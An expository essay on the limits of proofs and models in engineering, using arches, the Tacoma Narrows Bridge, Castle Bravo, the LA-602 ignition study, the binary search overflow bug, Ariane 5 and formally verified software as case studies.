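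Froude did all this without being able to calculate a ship's waves. The Contact Patch notes that even now no formula for wave-making resistance works for every hull, so designers usually use model tests or computer simulation. Froude needed to know only which forces mattered and how each changed with size. This supports Kosoy's claim that engineers need theory to interpret tests on smaller things, but that theory can fall far short of proving that the full-size system will work. Durand and Lesley needed similar knowledge to apply their tunnel tests to full-size propellers.

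### Whether the builders could have known

The masons' ratios contain no lengths, so nobody could have calculated a maximum size from them. Huerta's limit of 128 metres depends on the strength of the stone divided by its weight per cubic metre, which gives a length. To find the limit, a mason would have had to crush samples of stone and know why the result mattered. He could not have inferred it from successful arches of 10, 20 and 40 metres, because stability governed all of them.

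Small models would not have helped him either. A model arch made of loose blocks correctly shows whether the full-size arch will keep its shape. But the stresses in a one-tenth scale model are also a tenth as large, so the model can stand when the full-size arch would fail by crushing. A mason who trusted models because they had always been right about shape would have had no reason to expect this.

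Craftsmen could discover a limit when its effects appeared at the sizes they already built. Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling* reproduces part of Galileo's dialogue, in which the speakers admire the Venetian shipyard workers for expertise that came partly from inherited experience and partly from observation. One worker explains that a large ship needs extra supports at launch because it might break under its own weight. He knew from practice that ships do not scale in proportion, but not how quickly the danger grows.

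Masons could also see a particular building moving, but seeing it did not always prevent a collapse. In 1573 the tower over the crossing at Beauvais fell. The tower and the piers beneath it weighed about 10,000 tonnes, and there was not yet a nave to brace it on the west side. Vernhes and colleagues say that written accounts from the preceding months and even years describe a slow, visible failure.

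A builder who understood that his ratio kept the line of thrust inside the stone could at least have asked whether a new design might fail in some other way. But some builders used the ratios without knowing why they worked. Heyman (2025), in *Some Historical Notes*, cites the disputes over how to continue Milan Cathedral, when people still had the rules of proportion but seemed to be losing the intuitive reasons for them. Without those reasons, a later builder could not tell that the rules would stop working for structures governed by strength, such as the cables of a suspension bridge.

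## What happens when a theory leaves something out

A builder who knows why a rule works can ask where it will stop working. But if her explanation omits a cause that matters, her bridge can fail even though her calculations are correct. In Shah's example, a designer's bridge fails this way because of resonance, the large motion that builds up when a force pushes in time with a structure's natural swing.

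The designer's proof has to assume that the forces on the bridge will never exceed some value *K*, because no bridge can withstand unlimited force. Kosoy did not see how resonance could then bring the bridge down, since a bridge that stands under every force below *K* also stands under the small forces that cause resonance. She guessed that Shah meant forces that don't change with time. Shah first said that the designer had set *K* too low, then corrected himself, since resonance requires coordinated forces rather than large ones.

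Shah accepted Kosoy's point that a designer doesn't need a complete list of failure modes, but he asked her to imagine she had not yet seen a bridge collapse from resonance. She answered that the equations of motion would still show resonance.

### Working out the resonance

The simplest model of a bridge that can swing is a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with friction *c* resisting the motion. If *x* is the distance from the resting position and each prime mark stands for a rate of change, an outside force *F* moves the mass according to

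*m x*″ + *c x*′ + *k x* = *F*

Under a steady force the mass comes to rest, so the first two terms vanish and *x* = *F*/*k*. Suppose the bridge collapses if *x* ever exceeds *K*/*k*. A designer who considers only bridges at rest can then prove that no force up to *K* will destroy hers. The proof already fails if a force of *K* is applied suddenly, because a lightly damped mass overshoots to nearly twice *K*/*k* before it settles.

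Now let the force rise and fall with a peak of *F*₀, at the frequency *ω* at which the mass would swing by itself, so that *ω*² = *k*/*m*. In a swing at this frequency *x*″ = −*ω*²*x*, which makes the first term equal to −*kx* and cancels the third. Only friction is left to oppose the force, so the swing grows until its amplitude *A* satisfies *cωA* = *F*₀. Engineers describe friction by the damping ratio *z* = *c*/(2√(*km*)). Substituting this gives

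*A* = (1/2*z*) × *F*₀/*k*

The swing is therefore 1/(2*z*) times as large as the deflection under a steady force of the same size. If *z* is 0.01, the swing is 50 times as large, so a periodic force of *K*/50 can move the bridge as far as a steady force of *K*. The swing builds up gradually, reaching about 47 percent of its final size after 10 cycles and 96 percent after 50.

The force must also keep close to the natural frequency:

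| Frequency of the force, compared with the natural frequency | Size of the swing, compared with the steady deflection (*z* = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| Steady force | 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 5.2 |
| 99% | 36 |
| 100% | 50 |
| 110% | 4.7 |
| 200% | 0.33 |

Kosoy expected that real designers keep their bridges out of the dangerous frequency range. She described this as an assumption that somebody has to check independently.

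A designer could also prove that the bridge withstands every force below a limit, however it varies, which was Kosoy's first reading of Shah's example, but building such a bridge would be expensive. The worst pattern is a force that reverses abruptly at each half swing, which moves the mass about 64 times as far as a steady force would, so the bridge would have to be about 64 times as strong as the steady calculation requires. In practice the designer will assume something about the timing of the force instead, as Kosoy did when she later spoke of proving a bridge stable given the size of the outside forces and how they are spread over space and frequency. The designer can get evidence for such an assumption by measuring wind and traffic, but not from the equation.

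Both designers' theorems are valid, but the designer who left out mass could not have found resonance however carefully she reasoned. Starting from the equation of motion led the other designer to it without looking for it. Kosoy and Shah therefore disagree less about what mathematics can do than about whether people will choose a good enough model. The swinging-mass model also assumes that the outside force does not depend on how the bridge moves.

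### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

That assumption was false for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, the most famous bridge failure of the twentieth century. The bridge opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet (853 metres), then the third longest in the world. Its roadway was only 39 feet wide, and the girders that stiffened it were 8 feet deep, 1/350 of the span. The Golden Gate Bridge, which opened three years earlier, has trusses 25 feet deep, 1/168 of its span.

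Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma bridge, had good theoretical reasons for making it so slender. Engineers had once calculated suspension bridges as if the cables kept their shape under traffic, which meant that the girders had to do most of the load spreading. The deflection theory, which Josef Melan published in 1888, accounts for the movement of the cables. A truck pulls the cables out of shape, but the weight of the whole deck pulls them back. In a longer, heavier bridge, the cables provide more of the stiffness and the girders can provide less. Moisseiff and a colleague extended the theory to a steady wind from the side, which a heavy hanging deck resists much as a pendulum resists being pushed aside. The theory was more accurate than the one it replaced and saved a great deal of steel, but it dealt only with loads at rest.

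The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rose and fell so visibly in the wind that people called the bridge "Galloping Gertie" (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015, *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*). Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor who was advising on the motion, was on the bridge on 7 November 1940 with a camera, a surveyor's transit and a stopwatch. A few minutes after 10 a.m., in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, the deck suddenly stopped rising and falling and began to twist about its centre line 12 times a minute. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell into the water, and most of the remaining centre span followed about six minutes later. The only casualty was a dog that Farquharson had tried to rescue from a stranded car.

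The engineers Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff investigated for the federal government and reported in 1941. They found that the bridge had been strong enough for all the steady forces, including wind, that designers usually considered. They blamed its extreme flexibility and its small capacity to absorb the energy of motion. So Moisseiff's calculations had not been wrong about the loads they covered.

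In a 1991 article that Olson and colleagues summarise, the engineers K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan rejected the common explanation that resonance destroyed the bridge. *The New York Times* had given that explanation two days after the collapse, and widely used physics textbooks repeated it in the 1960s. Resonance requires a force with a rhythm of its own. If the wind had supplied one, the swing should have been largest at one wind speed and smaller above it, as in the table. Instead, the twisting grew stronger as the wind speed increased. The investigators of 1941 had already thought it very improbable that resonance with regularly shed eddies played an important part.

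The deck's own motion produced the force. As the deck twisted, large eddies formed above and below it, and the resulting pressures pushed it further in the direction in which it was already turning. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this with an equation that has no outside force at all:

*θ*″ + (*b* − *a*)*θ*′ + *ω*²*θ* = 0

Here *θ* is the angle of twist, *b* is the friction, and *a* is the push from the air, which depends on wind speed. In a light wind *a* is smaller than *b*, and any twist dies away. Once *a* exceeds *b*, the twist grows exponentially, as e^((*a* − *b*)*t*/2). If the net push were as weak as the friction in the earlier example, with a damping ratio of −0.01 instead of 0.01, each twist would be 6.5 percent larger than the last. At 12 twists a minute, the motion would double in 55 seconds and grow tenfold in about three minutes. The real deck lasted an hour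 because other effects slowed the growth.

A designer can avoid resonance by keeping a bridge's natural frequency away from the frequency of the force. This would not have worked at Tacoma, because the force took on whatever frequency the deck had. Engineers now build stiffer decks, add devices that absorb motion, and sometimes leave a slot along the middle of the road to even out the pressure.

Kosoy's theorem about the size and timing of outside forces remains true, but it would probably not have saved the bridge. A designer who measured the wind at the site before building would have had no reason to expect a strong force repeating 12 times a minute, because that force did not exist until the wind had a deck to twist. She could have put her measurements into the equation for a swinging mass and concluded that the bridge was safe.

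She also needed a model of the air to find the danger, and one existed for aircraft. In 1935, Theodore Theodorsen of NACA had published a mathematical theory of flutter, which explains how air can feed energy into a vibrating wing. This is some support for Kosoy, since the relevant theory existed five years before the collapse. But bridge designers did not use it, and its formulas for thin, smooth wings would not have fitted a deck with flat-sided girders. When engineers later adapted the theory to bridges, they had to measure the air forces on model decks in wind tunnels.

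Designers could have taken a cruder warning from older bridges. Wind wrecked part of the Brighton Chain Pier in England in 1836 and a 1,010-foot span at Wheeling, on the Ohio River, in 1854. Witnesses in both places saw the deck heave and twist. John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, concluded that suspension bridges needed weight, stiff trusses and extra stays to control such motion. Even without a theory of air forces, a designer who followed his practice would have built a deeper deck at Tacoma.

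According to the 1941 investigators, designers had not realised that the forces which destroyed much lighter and shorter bridges could affect one as large as Tacoma Narrows. In effect, they had assumed that long modern spans behaved differently. The deflection theory made this plausible, because weight does stiffen a long bridge against steady loads. But experience had not established how slender a bridge could safely be. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which opened in 1939, had girders 11 feet deep over a span of 2,300 feet. It also moved in the wind, but its deck was almost twice as wide as that of Tacoma Narrows, and it stayed up long enough for engineers to stiffen it.

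### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

The usual explanation concerns the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen that no American hydrogen bomb had used before. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily and releases much of the bomb's energy. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert. But a fast enough neutron also breaks lithium-7 into helium and tritium, releasing another neutron to continue the process. If so, the designers failed to count more than half of the lithium as fuel.

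Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise says that the designers misjudged how much the fuel would contribute. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on legal challenges to a particle collider, blames a somewhat different reaction, in which lithium-7 gives off two neutrons and turns into lithium-6. It adds that the same mistake tripled the yield of the later Castle Romeo test, to 11 megatons. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats Bravo as a failure of the model rather than of the underlying theory, because the scientists understood the physics but left out a reaction.

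The explanation may be wrong, though. Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that it is often repeated but false. If they are right, Bravo is still an example of a badly mistaken prediction in a field with excellent theory, but not of the omission that made it famous.

The yield did not surprise everyone involved. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history of the test for the Department of Defense, cite a message that Los Alamos sent on 18 February 1954. At the request of the test's scientific staff, the designers had calculated an upper limit, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". This limit was close to the actual yield. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says instead that the explosion was almost double the estimated maximum, but a message from before the test is better evidence. The staff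 used the maximum yield to plan how to protect people and the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, set the distances for aircraft using his own limit, which was higher than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion.

The precautions against fallout failed, mainly, it seems, because the planners drew a bad inference from experience. Before the Mike test of 1952, nobody knew how fallout from such a large explosion would behave, so the planners evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, but monitors found puzzlingly little contamination. The planners of Castle concluded from this that they could leave the islanders where they were. Bravo then overexposed about 665 people on nearby atolls to radiation, and a fisherman on a Japanese boat died.

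Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo's fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on the yield. The cloud from the 7-megaton Castle Union test rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide within ten minutes, not very different from Bravo's. Bravo stood on a coral reef, so its cloud also carried more of the heavy particles that fall out quickly. The winds differed from the forecast by only about ten degrees at the important heights, within the normal error. So a better calculation of the yield would probably not have protected the islanders. The planners had relied on one earlier explosion without knowing why so little of its fallout had come down where they could measure it.

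### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists in the same weapons programme had already calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, a risk that nobody could test safely. Some of them had wondered about this during the war. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk such a fire, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in 1946 in LA-602, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report. The first atomic bombs had exploded by then without igniting the air, but the three were also considering thermonuclear bombs.

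The main concern was nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If a bomb made some of the air hot enough, the nitrogen nuclei in that air would react with one another, and the energy they released might heat the surrounding air until it reacted too. But hot air also loses energy, because the nuclei transfer energy to electrons, the electrons radiate it, and the air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. The reaction can spread only if each new region of air gains energy faster than it loses it.

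Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch, which gave each nucleus a target area of about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The largest target area measured for nitrogen with neutrons was about an eighth of a barn, a sixteenth of what they assumed. They also assumed that all the energy from a reaction stayed where it was released. They checked whether hydrogen in steam rising from the ocean could add much to the reaction and concluded that it could not.

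Even with these assumptions, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air grew hotter, which they found disquieting. But they calculated that only bombs much larger than those under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures. Radiation escaping from a large volume of hot air would also draw additional energy from the electrons and stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

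Predicting a bomb's most probable yield is different, because leaving out any important reaction makes the prediction wrong. A designer who wants to know only whether the gains can exceed the losses can safely leave out anything that would increase the losses, and even a source of energy if it is smaller than her deliberate exaggeration. A designer who applied the same policy to Bravo would have counted lithium-7 as fuel until she had evidence that it was not. Froude had reasoned in a similar way when he set upper and lower limits on the friction of long hulls instead of waiting for an exact law.

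In their summary, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller claimed only that no self-sustaining reaction "is likely to be started". They left open the remote possibility that the atmosphere could burn in a less simple way than the one they had analysed. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactivity. Because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, they thought further work highly desirable.

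### What a theorem covers

Ord and colleagues give a formula for how much such an argument should reassure anyone. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. A scientist who calculates a risk gives the probability of *X* on the assumption that *A* is true. The probability that matters is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same reasoning applies to the designer who proved her bridge safe under steady forces. Her risk is zero if the model is right, but if she thinks there is one chance in 100 that it omits something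 important, and one in 10 that the bridge would then fall, she should put the risk at one in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. A proof protects mainly against calculation errors, and even that protection can fail when real computers do the arithmetic. People could have found an error in the model, like Moisseiff's, using what they already knew. An error in the theory may be impossible for anyone to find at the time. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was warming the Earth.

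People can examine the same model for years without noticing an omission. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists had to consider whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below about two in a billion per year, based on the survival of stars and planets through similar collisions in nature. The analysis had around 30 steps, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could be alive to observe the Earth's destruction, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The omission turned out to be harmless, but no one could have known that before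 correcting it.

Separate arguments for the same conclusion help if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had several reasons to think the air would not burn. An unexpectedly fast nitrogen reaction would have weakened their comparison of energy gains with losses and their argument that the reaction would stop in a large volume, but it would not have affected their estimate of how much air a bomb could heat. A critic who doubted the reaction rate would therefore have had to rely mainly on that estimate.

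A designer can use a theorem to find consequences of her assumptions that she might otherwise overlook, which is how she can discover resonance without having seen it. But she cannot use it to find a force or reaction that those assumptions exclude, and a more rigorous proof does not make such an omission less likely. She has to estimate that likelihood from other evidence, such as how often similar models have failed and how hard people have tried to find something missing from this one. She also needs to know the probability of disaster if the model is wrong, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what this probability is for collider accidents.

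## Programs written without proof, and proofs of programs

A program should be easier to prove things about than a bridge or a bomb. Programmers write down every instruction, and the computer's designers specify what each instruction does, so a proof should not leave out some undiscovered force or reaction. Yet programmers seldom prove anything about their work, and most of it runs well enough for people to depend on it every day.

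### Why software turned out better than expected

Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who had developed one of the standard logics for proving programs correct, tried to explain this in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He thought it had been reasonable twenty years earlier to predict that unreliability would severely limit the size of programs, and that software controlling aircraft or reactors would be dangerous. Professional programmers left between one and ten errors in every thousand lines they delivered, and any error could in principle disrupt a whole system. Fears about unreliability led to a large research effort on proofs of correctness.

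The prediction failed. By 1996 telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, which programmers updated thousands of times a year. Hoare also cited Donald MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths that could reliably be attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors accounted for only ten or so, most of them due to wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment. Programmers had proved very little of the world's software correct, so proof could not explain this reliability. Hoare credited four practices common to all engineering.

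Hoare thought good management was one reason that programs written without proof were reliable. Good managers made designers study the customer's needs before anyone wrote code, and then explain to experienced colleagues why the design would work. If those colleagues were not satisfied, the designers had to try again. These discussions were mostly informal, which Hoare accepted because he thought that people fluent in mathematics could reason informally with remarkable reliability, and that early tests would catch the misprints they overlooked. He reserved formal calculation for the parts where bugs would be most dangerous and hardest to find by testing, such as the procedures for recovering from a failure.

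Testing was harder to explain, because tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. Hoare compared it to factory inspection, where inspectors test a product mainly to check the methods that produced it. If a program passes severe tests at the first attempt, its programmers were probably also careful with the parts nobody tested. He said the most reliable code came from teams that had survived ten years or more of tests and deadlines, and he listed intuition among their qualifications. This is an argument for trusting experienced people about untested cases, as long as the new program requires the same skills as their earlier ones.

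Programmers also improve software by debugging, or correcting each error as it appears. Hoare compared this to swatting mosquitoes instead of draining the swamp. Swatting should not work, but it would if there were two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a much more numerous kind that hardly ever bites. He conjectured that software errors divide the same way. In a mature system, a typical newly found error might not recur for 5,000 years. If users find a hundred such errors a year, the code must contain about half a million of them, and correcting every one found would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20 percent. Users can live with the remaining errors because they use even general-purpose programs in highly stereotyped ways.

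The last practice was over-engineering. Civil engineers try to make a beam at least twice as strong as the worst load requires. Programmers reserve more memory than they expect to need, avoid clever shortcuts, and check for conditions that other code should have ruled out. In some systems, separate auditing programs look for implausible records and reset them to safe values. Hoare reported that such audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Telephone users do not notice the occasional loss of data, but he would not recommend the method for air traffic control.

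Hoare thought theory played a small direct role in programming and a larger indirect one. Programmers once wrote code full of jumps from one place to another. The Böhm–Jacopini theorem showed that any task could be done without jumps, which persuaded managers at IBM to require a simpler structure. Hoare argued that such code is easier to understand for the same reason it is easier to prove correct. Research on logic also led to data types, which let a computer check that a program never uses, say, a name where it needs a number. Shah's success with new programming problems therefore comes partly from theory built into the languages he uses, as well as from the proved algorithms Kosoy mentioned.

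Hoare's explanation of debugging implies that a reliable program may be reliable only for the way people use it now, because programmers have removed the errors that matter for that use. He noted that the error rate often shoots up again when they deliver a new version. The computer scientist John Regehr, returning to Hoare's paper 16 years later, thought that computers still mostly worked but that security had become software's great weakness. Attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never supply, so an error that might cause trouble once in 5,000 years of normal use can cause trouble as soon as somebody finds it. Regehr knew of no better remedy than fully proving security properties, though he found proofs about real systems "almost unbelievably difficult" to produce.

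Regehr also believed that the number of deaths reliably attributed to software was still not much larger than ten. One of his readers was sure that mishaps with medical scanners alone caused more than 100 deaths a year. Neither gave data. Another reader objected that deaths were the wrong measure, because most software failures cost money or destroy people's work.

### A search that Bentley proved and tested

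Shah and Kosoy discussed a program that searches for an item in an array, a numbered list in a computer's memory, by checking each entry in turn. If the entries are in order, binary search is much faster. It keeps two markers, *low* and *high*, at the ends of the range where the item could be, and checks the entry halfway between them. If that entry is too small, the item can only be above it, so *low* moves to the position just after it. If the entry is too large, *high* moves to the position just before it. Each step roughly halves the range, so searching a billion entries takes about 30 steps.

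The proof is short. If the item is in the array, it always lies between *low* and *high*. Each step either finds the item or shrinks the range, so the program must eventually find it or run out of places to look. Jon Bentley, a computer scientist, gave a proof of this kind in his book *Programming Pearls* and also tested the program. Two decades later, *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that the program fails on very large arrays. Joshua Bloch had attended Bentley's lecture on binary search as a student, and he had made the same mistake in the version he wrote for Java's standard library. The mistake had been there for about nine years when it broke somebody's program.

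The error is in the line that finds the halfway point by adding *low* to *high* and dividing by two. Java stores each marker in 32 binary digits, which can represent whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If a sum is too large, the computer keeps only the last 32 digits, which in this case has the effect of subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Suppose that *low* has reached 1,200,000,000 and *high* is 1,500,000,000:

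| | Ordinary arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| *low* + *high* | 2,700,000,000 | −1,594,967,296 |
| Half of the sum | 1,350,000,000 | −797,483,648 |

No array has an entry at position −797,483,648, so a Java program stops with an error. In C, the result is unpredictable. Calculating *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2 instead fixes the bug. Here that means adding 150,000,000 to 1,200,000,000, and no intermediate result is too large.

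For a long time, no number of searches could have revealed the error. The sum of the two markers can exceed the limit only if an array has more than 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion. Bloch said that arrays of a billion entries were inconceivable when Bentley wrote his book but had become common at Google by 2006. Programmers had bought more memory and were running the same code on larger arrays than before.

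Bentley's proof didn't reveal the error either, because it treated *low* and *high* as ordinary whole numbers, which have no maximum. The proof is still correct for such numbers. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, quotes Bentley's comment that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards", which Bentley followed by asking how to prove the program free of errors such as word overflow, the kind of error Bloch later reported. Bentley and his readers nevertheless went on using the program.

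The example shows why people should ask about the conditions behind a long record or a valid proof before trusting it. Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program even after proving it correct. Nobody in the 1980s could have tested this one on a billion entries, but they could have run a scaled-down test. With 8-bit markers, the largest number is 127. In an array of 100 entries numbered from 0, a search for something in the upper half soon has *low* at 50 and *high* at 99. Their sum should be 149, but 8-bit arithmetic gives −107, and the search fails. A programmer would think of shrinking the markers along with the array only if she knew that their relative size mattered. Froude needed this kind of similarity rule for his ships.

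Bloch's fix for C also contained a mistake. It relied on the result of an overflow that the C standard at the time left undefined. Bloch corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed it out.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence because a number was too large for the space reserved for it. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the faulty software had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

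Both rockets used an inertial reference system, a unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, software aligns the unit by calculating which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4 this software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, although its results were meaningless once the rocket had left the ground. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its builders kept it. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

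The alignment software calculated a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold whole numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the quantity exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, did the same about a twentieth of a second later and sent a diagnostic message to the main computer. The main computer treated the message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air and broke apart.

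The programmers had analysed every operation that might fail as this conversion did, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one whose conversion failed, because they wanted to use no more than 80 percent of the computer's capacity and had reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning was sound for Ariane 4. But if the variable that caused the failure grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, even a fivefold margin on Ariane 4 would have disappeared on Ariane 5.

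The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the source code did not include the reason three variables were unprotected. Reviewers outside the project would have had great difficulty finding the assumption, let alone noticing that it had become false.

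A formal proof would have helped only if its author had used the right trajectory. To prove that the conversion could not fail, she would have needed to state an upper limit for the value being converted, and someone could then have compared that limit with the planned flight. But if she had worked from the official specification, she might have taken the limit from Ariane 4 and produced a proof that was valid for that rocket but not for Ariane 5. The engineers had a theory of how Ariane 5 would fly and had predicted its trajectory, but they didn't use the prediction here.

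Engineers could also have found the error without a real flight, by feeding the unit simulated signals based on the planned trajectory. The Board concluded that this would have revealed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced the whole sequence of failures. The project had originally planned to include the real units in its simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it decided to use substitute software, partly because it regarded the units as already fully tested. The Board considered the arguments for this decision technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had established how a unit would behave on Ariane 5.

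The spare unit gave no protection because it shared the design mistake. The designers had included it to guard against random hardware failures, which rarely strike two units at once. The Board criticised the practice of presuming software correct until a fault is found, and recommended treating it as faulty until it is shown to be correct. It also told the project to identify every unstated assumption in the code about the values it would receive, and to give the documents justifying the code as much attention as the code itself.

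### What verification has prevented

Engineers now have machine-checked proofs of some substantial programs, including compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a processor can carry out. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compared ordinary compilers with CompCert, whose translation steps are largely covered by such a proof. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs, then compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. If one version's output differed from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

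In three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced faulty programs without warning. Of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 were in the middle stage, where the compiler rearranges a program to make it run faster. In CompCert, they found none of the bugs typical of this stage.

CompCert had other faults. Six were in the front end, which reads the programmer's code and which the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because the developers had left a limit out of their mathematical description of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the 16-bit space for it could go no lower than −32,768. The developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject numbers that were out of range, and it did. After the reports, CompCert's main developer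 extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011, and never found it producing a faulty program.

This is good evidence that proofs can help with untried cases. Csmith was designed to combine features of C in ways that programmers seldom do. People had used GCC heavily, but mostly on ordinary code, and its record there did not carry over to unusual programs. CompCert's proof did carry over, as far as testing with Csmith could show. Csmith did not generate programs with text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves, so the comparison does not cover those.

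Testing and repair also improved the ordinary compilers. Across the versions Yang and colleagues examined, the rate at which GCC and another compiler, LLVM, crashed on random programs fell at least a thousandfold. The researchers thought automated proof could not address many of the remaining bugs, because nobody had written down precisely what the compiler was supposed to check.

Proofs about distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, show a similar division between proved and unproved parts. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and any computer can fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months of searching,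 they found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network or disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected a whole request to arrive at once and crashed when it received part of one |
| Specification | 2 | Programmers could disable IronFleet's protection against repeated requests, and the proof would still succeed |
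| Tools for checking the proof | 3 | If the proving program crashed, IronFleet's tools could report that any program was correct |

The connecting code was usually only a few hundred lines long. The researchers knew where to look for bugs because the proofs' assumptions had to lie in the specification, the tools or the boundary with unproved code. They wrote tests for these places that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Puckett's theory of wings likewise gave engineers specific assumptions to test.

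One of the specification bugs was partly a disagreement about the meaning of "linearizability", the property that IronFleet claimed. Fonseca and colleagues expected a linearizable system to carry out each request exactly once, but IronFleet's developers said they did not understand the term that way. Their program did ignore repeated requests, but the specification did not require it to, so the proof would not have exposed the mistake if a later programmer had removed this behaviour by accident.

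For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports from four unproved distributed systems in practical use. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems were larger, had many more features and had been used by far more people. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, also objected that the useful comparison is with what other methods could achieve given the same resources. The eight months of searching do suggest that the proofs eliminated protocol bugs, but the study could not show whether testing with the same resources would have made the whole system more reliable.

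### Programs and proofs written by machines

The main practical objection to proof has always been the work it takes. Language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, may reduce that work. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, gave a model existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and had it add the annotations the checker needs. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, succeeded on 86 percent of the programs in a standard collection with their software and 70 percent without it.

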